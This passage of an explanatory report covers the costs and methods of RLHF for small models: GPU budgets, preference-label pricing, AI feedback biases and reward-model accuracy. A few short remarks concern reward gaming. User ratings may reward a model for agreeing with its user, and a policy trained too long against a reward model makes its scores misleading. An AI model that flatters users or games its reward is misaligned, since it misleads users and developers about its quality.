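The 16-bit weights can then serve for both training and generation, so the second copy goes as well. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the count is:

| | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for generation | 14.2 GiB | Shared |
| Weights for training | 14.2 GiB | 14.2 GiB |
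| 32-bit master copy | 28.4 GiB | – |
| Rounding remainder | – | 3.0 GiB |
| Optimiser state | 56.7 GiB | 0.6 GiB |
| **Total** | **113 GiB** | **18 GiB** |

This count leaves out gradients, activations and the attention cache. The measured peak memory for the whole run was 22.5 GiB, which fits on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 32 GB.

The full 7-billion-parameter run took 500 steps and 7.3 hours. The model averaged 43.0% on six maths test sets. Six published models trained from the same base averaged 42.1% and cost between $54 and $1,077 each to train. A model trained the ordinary way with Chung and Du's own software scored 40.1% and cost $46.42 to train on two H100s.

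### The same work in other libraries

Chung and Du also timed 100 steps of the same workload in five other libraries. Each step had 16 maths problems with eight answers to each, of up to 3,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter results were:

| Library | RTX 5090s | Hours | Cost | H100s | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketRL | 1 | 2.2 | $1.40 | 1 | 1.8 | $4.99 |
| Oat | 2 | 5.0 | $6.42 | 1 | 4.9 | $13.87 |
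| OpenRLHF | 2 | 5.9 | $7.58 | 1 | 10.5 | $29.46 |
| LoGRA | 4 | 3.0 | $7.63 | 2 | 9.3 | $52.30 |
| verl | 4 | 4.8 | $12.45 | 1 | 5.8 | $16.29 |
| TRL | 2 | 12.1 | $15.67 | 1 | 4.6 | $12.94 |

The comparison favours PocketRL somewhat. Each library ran on the smallest number of GPUs that could complete a step, so most of the other libraries had to move data to and from the computer's slower main memory. A team with more GPUs would see a smaller difference. At 1.5 billion parameters, where memory is less of a problem, 100 steps cost $1.17 with PocketRL, $1.62 with TRL, $1.95 with Oat, $2.18 with verl and $2.33 with OpenRLHF.

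At $1.40 per 100 steps, 500 steps should have cost $7, but the full run cost $4.71. Later steps probably took less time because the model's answers shortened during training, from roughly 1,100 tokens to about 600. If chat replies get longer during RLHF, a budget based on the first hundred steps will be too low.

The costs rest on average rental prices from up to four providers on 25 November 2026:

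| GPU | Average price per hour |
|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | $0.65 |
| A100, 80 GB, PCIe version | $1.03 |
| A100, 80 GB, faster SXM version | $1.87 |
| H100, 80 GB, PCIe version | $2.82 |
| H100, 80 GB, faster SXM version | $3.28 |

Prices vary a lot between providers. For the SXM version of the H100, they ranged from $2.27 to $4.89.

LoRA alone can reduce the cost of a run to $9. An earlier project, *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with a verifiable reward, using two L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. The best model cost $8 to train and $1 to evaluate. Training raised its average score on six benchmarks from 41.2% to 50.6%.

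The $9 paid only for the last stage of training, because the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek R1. Wang and colleagues also picked the best of several saved versions of the model, apparently by its scores on the same benchmarks they reported. One of these, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so the rise from 23.3% to 43.3% amounts to six more correct answers.

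### What a reward model adds

A reward model reads each finished response once, which takes far less time than generating it. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model with 1,024 maths rollouts per step and a verifiable reward. Each step took 582 seconds, including 38 for the critic to read the responses and 151 to train it. The 38 seconds can serve as an estimate of a reward model's reading time.

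A reward model of the same size would process the same text as the critic. Without the critic, a step would take about 393 seconds, and adding a reward model would make it about 10% longer. A reference model also has to process every response, which would add about another 10%. If these proportions held for PocketRL, its $4.71 run would still cost less than $6.

Memory is a bigger problem. PocketRL changes all the weights, so it has no adapter to switch off and must keep a separate copy of the reference model. Two frozen 7-billion-parameter models at 16 bits would raise the peak from 22.5 GiB to about 51 GiB, too much for an RTX 5090. At 4 bits, the peak would be just under 30 GiB, which leaves little room. The program could also load the frozen models only when it needs them, but this would add some time.

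Scoring becomes much slower if the reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Such a model may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens per judgement, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Judging a 300-token chat reply could then take longer than writing it.

The same survey found that the reported compute for training the reward model ranged from a few GPU-hours to several thousand, and was generally lowest when training used small datasets or LoRA.

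### Prices of runs with a learned reward

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) is one of the few papers that give the full compute cost of RLHF on a small model. It describes training at the 7-billion-parameter scale with a learned reward model and a learned safety model that detects unsafe responses. A full training cycle took 232 to 240 GPU-hours on four A100s, or $434 to $449 at the November 2026 price for the SXM version. Training the safety model took three to five hours on the same four GPUs, or about $22 to $37.

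This is more than 90 times the price of PocketRL's run. If scoring adds only about a tenth to each step, most of the difference must come from the software, the GPUs and the amount of training rather than from learned rewards. An efficient program could therefore probably run RLHF at this scale for much less than $440.

Li and colleagues froze a critic that had learned to predict whether maths answers were correct, and used its predictions as the reward. With this learned reward, 300 steps on the 4-billion-parameter model took 281 A100 GPU-hours, or about $525 at the SXM price, excluding the 800 steps of PPO that produced the critic. Ordinary PPO with a verifiable reward took 388 GPU-hours, or about $726.

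For planning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a simple formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3600} \times \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests about $200 for trial runs on an 8-billion-parameter model before moving to a larger one. The estimate is illustrative, but it lies between the two extremes above.

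### Hosted services

A developer can also pay a company to run the GPUs. Thinking Machines offers a service called Tinker, in which the customer writes the training program and the company generates the responses and updates a LoRA adapter. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists these prices per million tokens for its smallest models:

| Model | Reading prompts | Generating | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
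| Qwen3.5-4B | $0.33 | $1.01 | $0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.30 | $0.81 | $1.46 |

A chat run on Qwen3-8B with 500 steps, 128 rollouts per step, 200-token prompts and 300-token replies would cost about $28 on Tinker. Generating 19.2 million tokens costs $11.52, reading the prompts costs $2.50, and training on all 32 million tokens costs $14.08. Running the reference model for a KL penalty could add another $14, because Tinker charges the training price even when a training client only reads text. The reward model would be extra. PocketRL's run cost $4.71 with the same number of rollouts and longer responses, but that price depends on the developer being able to set up the software and keep the GPU busy.

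Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Tinker in June 2026, so the service no longer offers any model below 4 billion parameters.

Other providers charge in different ways, and some offer less:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives a price of $100 per hour of core training time for o4-mini, a model that customers can't download. One hour costs as much as 21 PocketRL runs.
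- **Fireworks AI:** Fireworks AI has withdrawn its managed reinforcement fine-tuning. Customers now write their own training loop on its Training API.
- **Together AI:** Together AI's *Pricing* covers supervised training and DPO, which it bills per token according to model size and method. Hosting the finished model on a dedicated endpoint costs extra, by the minute.

### From one run to a whole project

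Unusually, *Tina* reports the cost of the whole project as well as its best run. The best saved version of the model cost $9. Completing that run and evaluating all its saved versions cost $32, with slightly more spent on evaluation than on training. All the experiments in the paper cost $526, or 58 times the headline $9, which is within Lambert's estimate of 10 to 100 times for developing a recipe.

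Even $526 is low for a project of this kind, because Wang and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work and chose not to search for better ones. PocketRL's $4.71 excludes evaluation, idle time, storage and the experiments that produced the method. An autonomous AI agent did much of that experimental work, and Chung and Du then repeated and extended it.

Experiments that need several large runs get expensive quickly. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for each run at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and every extra comparison in the paper needed another run of about the same size. The runs used H200s, which are newer than H100s. Even at the H100's price, each run would cost roughly $800 to $950.

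Calls to other models can add substantially to the cost. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) included 24 reinforcement learning runs on Tinker with a model of 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Training and related generation cost about $4,000, and calls to commercial models for judging and for rewriting prompts added more than $1,000. An RLHF project that uses a commercial model to compare responses would have a similar expense.

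A budget should include failed runs, even though they are hard to predict. Before Li and colleagues found a stable recipe, their runs failed, with the model's outputs becoming either too uniform or steadily more random. Santacroce and colleagues tried several times but could not stop a model trained with ordinary LoRA PPO from repeating its answers on Stack Exchange questions.

A project with 20 full-length runs would cost about $120 in GPU time at $6 per run and about $8,800 at $440. At the lower price, an engineer's time will almost certainly cost more than the GPUs, so software that is easy to use and debug makes sense even if each run takes longer. At the higher price, it is worth spending a few days making the training program more efficient before starting the experiments.

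## What does the human feedback cost?

Human preference labels can easily cost a small project more than its GPUs. Estimates for 10,000 human comparisons range from $3,000 to $100,000, while a full training run with learned rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $440. Another language model can label 10,000 pairs for between a few dollars and about $600, so many new teams buy no human data.

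### A small model's labels cost as much as a large one's

An annotator has to read the prompt and both responses before choosing between them. The time depends on the length and difficulty of the text, so a 300-word reply takes as long to read whether the model that wrote it has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. Mercor's *What is RLAIF in AI alignment, and how does it work?*, a guide from a company that sells human data, puts the time at minutes per pair for a person and seconds for a language model.

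In HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from Nvidia, the average pair consists of a conversation of about 2,600 characters and two responses of about 1,700 characters each. That is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. At least three people judged each pair, so an average pair took at least 12 minutes of reading in total.

Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, estimates that going from 70 billion parameters to between 7 and 13 billion makes computing about ten times cheaper, while the human cost per pair stays the same. Labels therefore take up more of the budget as the model shrinks. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the 2024 revenues of labelling companies with estimates of what developers spent on computing, and concludes that labels may already be the larger expense for the biggest developers.

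### Why labels go out of date

Labels bought for one language model can only partly be reused for later ones. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and language models differ in phrasing, length and formatting. Lambert therefore advises collecting labels on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one.

The model changes during reinforcement learning, so its responses become less like the labelled ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward model "stale" when this happens. Developers usually collect new labels on the newer responses and retrain the reward model. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

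Lambert concedes that the evidence for fresh labels is thin, and one study got good results without them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on responses from 17 language models and used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of them. Llama's score on Arena Hard, an automatic chat benchmark, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Labels on other models' responses can therefore help, at least when the reward model has 70 billion parameters. A smaller reward model may be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

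### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Most developers that want human labels buy them from a company that recruits and manages annotators. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks.

Finding a vendor can take a while. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and favour customers who are well known or have large budgets, and they may schedule maths and coding work weeks ahead. Their standard terms often forbid customers from publishing the data. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

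The customer and vendor then agree on written instructions. Under the HelpSteer3 instructions, annotators place each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They can also mark a pair as having no valid response. They may search the web but not use a language model. For code, they must consider comments and style as well as correctness.

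The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, when the developer checks the labels and clarifies the instructions with the vendor. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers throw out much of the early data and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Throughout, the developer has to keep a model online to generate responses and have its training and evaluation software ready, because labels become outdated if they sit unused.

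A team without that preparation can spend the money and get little for it. This happened to Lambert's team at Hugging Face, according to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in his newsletter, Interconnects. The team bought six weeks of comparisons of its own model's responses but saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. In the last weeks, it was still paying for labels on responses from models it had little confidence in.

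Newcomers also have few examples to copy. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open-model developer has released all its human preference data together with the methods it used to collect that data. He says Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest.

### Prices per comparison

In 2023, Lee and colleagues published a still-cited estimate of the cost of human and AI labels. Google Cloud's annotation service then charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification tasks. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so a human comparison would cost $0.67. For the AI price, they assumed that GPT-4 would read an 830-token prompt and write 61 tokens of reasoning, then repeat this with the summaries in the opposite order. At OpenAI's prices at the time, that would cost $0.06 per comparison. The estimate excludes the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

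Large contracts seem to cost far more per comparison. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* estimates that Meta paid $6 million to $10 million for the million or more comparisons used for Llama 2, or roughly $6 to $10 each. Sarr values a million of the same comparisons at only $300,000 to $670,000, using Lee and colleagues' $0.67 per comparison as the upper price.

Longer texts and repeated judgements could explain most of this gap. At Google's 2023 rate, judging a 1,000-word HelpSteer3 pair would cost $2.20 with one annotator and $6.60 with three. A developer labelling short replies with one annotator per pair can therefore expect to pay much less than Meta did. Specialists cost more. Sarr puts them at $5 to $50 per pair but gives no source.

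Current contract prices are mostly private. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe how their two vendors set annotators' pay but give no rates. Prices for AI feedback are easier to find. Labeling one comparison with Qwen3-8B would cost $0.0004 at Thinking Machines' listed prices, assuming the token counts that Lee and colleagues used.

The table applies these prices to 10,000 comparisons, slightly more than the 9,125 in Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset.

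| Labeller | Basis of the price | Per comparison | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Llama 2 contracts, estimate by Interconnects | $6–10 | $60,000–100,000 |
| People | Google Cloud's 2023 rate, from Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| People | Simple choices, low estimate by Sarr | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's 2023 prices, from Lee and colleagues | $0.06 | $600 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | GPU time, estimate by Sarr | $0.026 | $260 |
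| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines' listed prices | $0.0004 | $4 |

Sarr's $0.026 includes some training of the model. Generating and judging the responses accounts for about half of it.

At $0.67 each, 10,000 human labels cost about as much as 15 training runs at $440 each. But one set of labels can serve a whole project, and in a project with 20 such runs, the labels cost about three-quarters as much as the GPUs. At the Llama 2 price, the labels would cost 7 to 11 times as much as the GPUs. If an efficient program cuts the cost of each run to $6, even the cheapest human labels cost 25 times as much as all 20 runs.

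### Public datasets

The simplest way to save money is to use existing comparisons. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 of them, which would cost $240,000 to $400,000 at the Llama 2 price. Its licence allows commercial use. About 46% of the pairs cover general questions, and the rest cover science, code and 13 languages other than English. Some of the responses came from models with as few as 2 billion parameters, so the data includes some of the mistakes that small models make.

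Wang and colleagues also filtered the labels. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed best, then dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points. This removes careless work, but also questions on which sensible people disagree. The filtering helps explain the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

A public dataset reflects the instructions its annotators received, which may not suit another project. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's coding pairs picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on one benchmark, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect the low score arose because their annotators also judged comments and style, while the benchmark measures only correctness.

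Older datasets can be even less useful. Lee and colleagues tried Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on online forums. After they corrected for response length, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of datasets with GPT-4's labels, such as UltraFeedback.

### AI feedback and its biases

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels by training the same policy, PaLM 2 XS, on each. PaLM 2 XS is a small Google model, though Google has not published its parameter count. The much larger PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels. Human judges then compared the trained policies' outputs with those of the SFT model.

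| Task | Measure | SFT model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the SFT model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the SFT model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks are too small to be statistically significant. Part of the gain on summaries came from their greater length. Correcting for this lowers the win rates to 61% and 59%, but the two kinds of label still perform about equally well.

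Larger labelling models agree with people more often. PaLM 2 L matched the human choice 78% of the time, PaLM 2 S 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. The 78% is inflated because Lee and colleagues tested only pairs on which the human annotators had felt confident. Much of PaLM 2 XS's disagreement with people came from position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers reduces this bias but doubles the price.

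Even these poor labels were useful. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the data for its own training, people preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. A team without access to a large model to label its data could still make progress, at least on a task as simple as summarising a Reddit post.

According to Manning's page for Lambert's book, AI feedback is less noisy than human feedback but more biased. Noise is random error, which matters less as the dataset grows because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Bias pushes every label in the same direction, so training on more data reinforces it. GPT-4, for example, tends to favor its own responses and those of models trained to sound like it. A small model trained on its labels may learn to imitate GPT-4's style without becoming more helpful. Lambert also lists human biases toward flattery, long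 answers and certain kinds of formatting.

Lambert reports that AI labels do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Both could be true if human labels matter most on difficult or specialised tasks, which academic tests rarely cover.

A developer can also skip the comparisons and have a language model score every rollout from 1 to 10 during training. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained this way 60% of the time over summaries from a model trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's choices. This method has no reward model to become less accurate as the trained model changes, but the developer pays for new scores in every run. A run of 500 steps with 128 rollouts each needs 64,000 scores.

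### Sending only the hard cases to people

It would be cheaper to use an AI labeller for most pairs and people for the rest. Pairs on which the AI's label changes when the two responses are swapped are obvious candidates for human review. If this happened for 18% of 10,000 pairs, as with PaLM 2 L, the AI labels would cost $600 and people would judge 1,800 pairs for about $1,200. The total of $1,800 is just over a quarter of the $6,700 it would cost for people to label every pair. With a labeller as weak as PaLM 2 XS, people would have to judge 5,600 pairs and most of the saving would disappear.

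This test misses any bias that doesn't depend on order. A labeller that always picks the longer answer will pick it in both orders and look reliable, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs that seem easy.

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer work that uses a small set of human labels to correct for bias in a large set of AI labels, with mathematical guarantees of recovering human preferences.

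### Ratings from users and labels from code

A developer whose product is already in use can collect feedback from its users. Some applications have users choose the better of two responses, while others let them give a response a thumbs up or down. A rating of a single response doesn't make a preference pair, but algorithms such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation can use it directly for training. These ratings cost almost nothing and apply to the current model's responses to real prompts.

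User ratings are noisy, and they may reward the model for agreeing with its user, because the person rating the answer is the one who asked the question. If people chose an on-device model to keep their messages private, the developer would undermine the product by collecting those messages with the ratings.

For some tasks, code can label the pairs for free. Lambert gives the example of asking for a description of the ocean entirely in lowercase. The developer generates one response with the lowercase instruction and another without it, uses a program to confirm that only the first is in lowercase, and stores both as responses to the prompt with the instruction. This method suits small models well because many of their failures involve format, but it can't teach tact or clarity.

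### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Many comparisons improve a reward model very little because it could already have predicted the answer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the number of labels by collecting them only for pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

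For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small add-on networks that started from different random weights, and each one predicts the probability that a person would choose one response over the other. The program then selects the pair on which these predictions vary most:

$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \; \operatorname{Var}_{z}\big[\, p_z(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\big]$$

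Here $p_z$ is network $z$'s predicted probability that response $y$ will beat $y'$ for prompt $x$. If all 100 networks give a probability of 0.9, the variance is zero and a label would add little. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the label will show which half is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The method skips the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and selects the pair "positive" and "Neutral" for labeling.

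The program updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so each new batch compares responses from the latest policy. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained by the ordinary method on 200,000. At $0.67 per comparison, that would reduce the cost from $134,000 to less than $13,400.

The ordinary method in this test collected all its labels on the SFT model's responses before training began. Some of the tenfold saving therefore comes from using fresh responses, and selecting pairs would save less on its own. Earlier work on active selection reported twofold to fivefold savings. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

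In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices gave the feedback instead of people, and it also judged the final results. Its choices included some randomness but reflected one consistent set of preferences. Real annotators disagree with each other and interpret instructions differently, so the saving may be smaller with them.

Real annotators would also slow down training. According to Scale AI's *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned within 30 minutes, to train GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters. If labeling each batch of 64 took 30 minutes, 20,000 comparisons would take six and a half days. Leaving eight H100s idle for that time would cost about $4,100, much less than the $120,600 saved on labels. The software is a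 bigger obstacle for a small team, because Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

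## How is a reward model built, and how small can it be?

A reward model can be much smaller than the largest ones in use. In 2025, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on the average of seven benchmarks, mainly because it was trained on millions of carefully checked preference pairs. The smallest reward models still work, but style affects their scores more than it affects those of larger models. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good training run, because the reward model has to suit the policy, and even a good reward model's scores become misleading if the policy trains against it for too long.

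### From a language model to a score

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer. The new layer outputs a single score instead of one number for every token in the vocabulary. The score is taken at the end of the response, when the model has processed the whole text. The other layers keep what they learned about language.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

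$$P(\text{the annotator picks } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, and $\sigma$ turns that gap into a probability. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

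| Score gap | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A new reward model ranks responses no better than chance, so its loss starts near 0.69. The two replies to the panicking user scored 1.8 and 0.8, and a gap of 1 means that the model predicts 73% of annotators would choose the warmer one. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training the most, and a pair ranked correctly with a gap of 3 has almost no further effect.

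The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would therefore fit the annotator's choice as well as 1.8 and 0.8, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. This means a response that scores 1.8 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.8 on another. This does no harm in reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same prompt. The scale of the scores matters, however, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty.

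Developers have usually trained reward models on the preference pairs only once, to stop the models from memorising them. That may be too cautious. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

To test a reward model, the developer holds back some of the pairs and counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Scores on human labels can look surprisingly low. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.5% for a reward model trained from Llama 7B on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions.

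Part of the shortfall may come from the labels. Lambert points out that people's preferences change over time and with the way a question is framed. If a quarter of the labels go against what most people would choose, a perfect reward model will score 75%. One that judges 90% of the pairs correctly will score 70%, so a ten-point difference in real accuracy becomes a five-point difference in the score.

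The accuracy ceiling can be even lower. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated annotators using a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They turned its scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, then drew labels at random according to those probabilities. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% disagreed with the model's own ranking, so the model itself would have scored only 66.4% on them. A developer should therefore have two people label some of the same pairs before concluding that a reward model is bad.

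### Running it during training

Scoring rollouts is easiest if the policy and the reward model share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the program has to turn the policy's tokens back into text and split it again with the reward model's tokenizer. Malik and colleagues considered this too complicated, so they used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer.

A small reward model saves memory and computation. PocketRL with a 7-billion-parameter policy would need just under 30 GiB if it also held a reward model and a reference model of the same size at 4 bits. Using a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters instead would reduce this to about 27 GiB, even if that model were kept at 16 bits to avoid the rounding errors of quantisation. The smaller model would also need less than a tenth of the arithmetic to score each response.

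### How accuracy depends on size

The two most relevant benchmarks are *RewardBench* (2024) and RewardBench 2. *RewardBench* has pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A separate set has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

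The best evidence on size comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs. The "hard" pairs in the table are those from a third benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the worse response has the more impressive style.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Average of seven benchmarks |
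|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 89.9 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 93.0 | 74.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
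| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM, best earlier open model | 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 73.8 |

Size clearly helps, but so does the choice of starting model. The gap between the two 8-billion-parameter versions, which have different starting models, is larger than the gap between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions built from Qwen3. The 0.6- and 70-billion-parameter models both do little better than chance on the hard pairs, which suggests that sensitivity to style has as much to do with the training data as with size. The smallest model's clearest weakness is questions with several right answers, where it scored 34.0, compared with 86.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

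Data quality mattered more than quantity. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs, their reward model did not improve. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. The annotators improved the model by 0.4 points when they judged from the conversation and the two responses alone, and by 3.2 when they also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and other AI models to consult.

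Most small projects couldn't repeat this work, but they may not need all of it. In an early version of the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Developers can also download the finished models.

Even smaller reward models can do well on narrow tasks. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) uses ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. The prompt contains both responses and ends with a sentence that has a blank for the number of the better one, which the model fills with 0 or 1. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, plus one general model, and tested them on RewardBench.

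| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One general model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400-million-parameter specialist matches a model 175 times its size on reasoning, tested here on maths and code, and comes close on safety. It scores 11 points lower on chat, the area where a reward model is most needed for RLHF. Extra training on conversations raised its chat score to 83.9.

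The comparison also favors the small models because they are given both responses at once, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately. Pan acknowledges that this makes the test different. It also makes the models awkward to use in reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model can score eight rollouts for one prompt in eight passes, but comparing every pair takes 28.

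### Does a better benchmark score give a better policy?

The answer depends on what the developer does with the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork models score within that range. This is encouraging for small reward models, although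 an equal benchmark score doesn't guarantee equal results in training.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. For example, reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve a Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from your own SFT model. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to save money by downloading a reward model, and a good reason to choose one from the same line as the policy.

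An older paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for the quality of the reward model, which stands in for human judgement.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy tends to write three responses to a prompt: a bad one, a good one and a slightly better one. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them correctly, but the policy learns almost nothing from such small differences. A reward model that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 ranks the last two in the wrong order, but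 the policy quickly learns to avoid the bad response.

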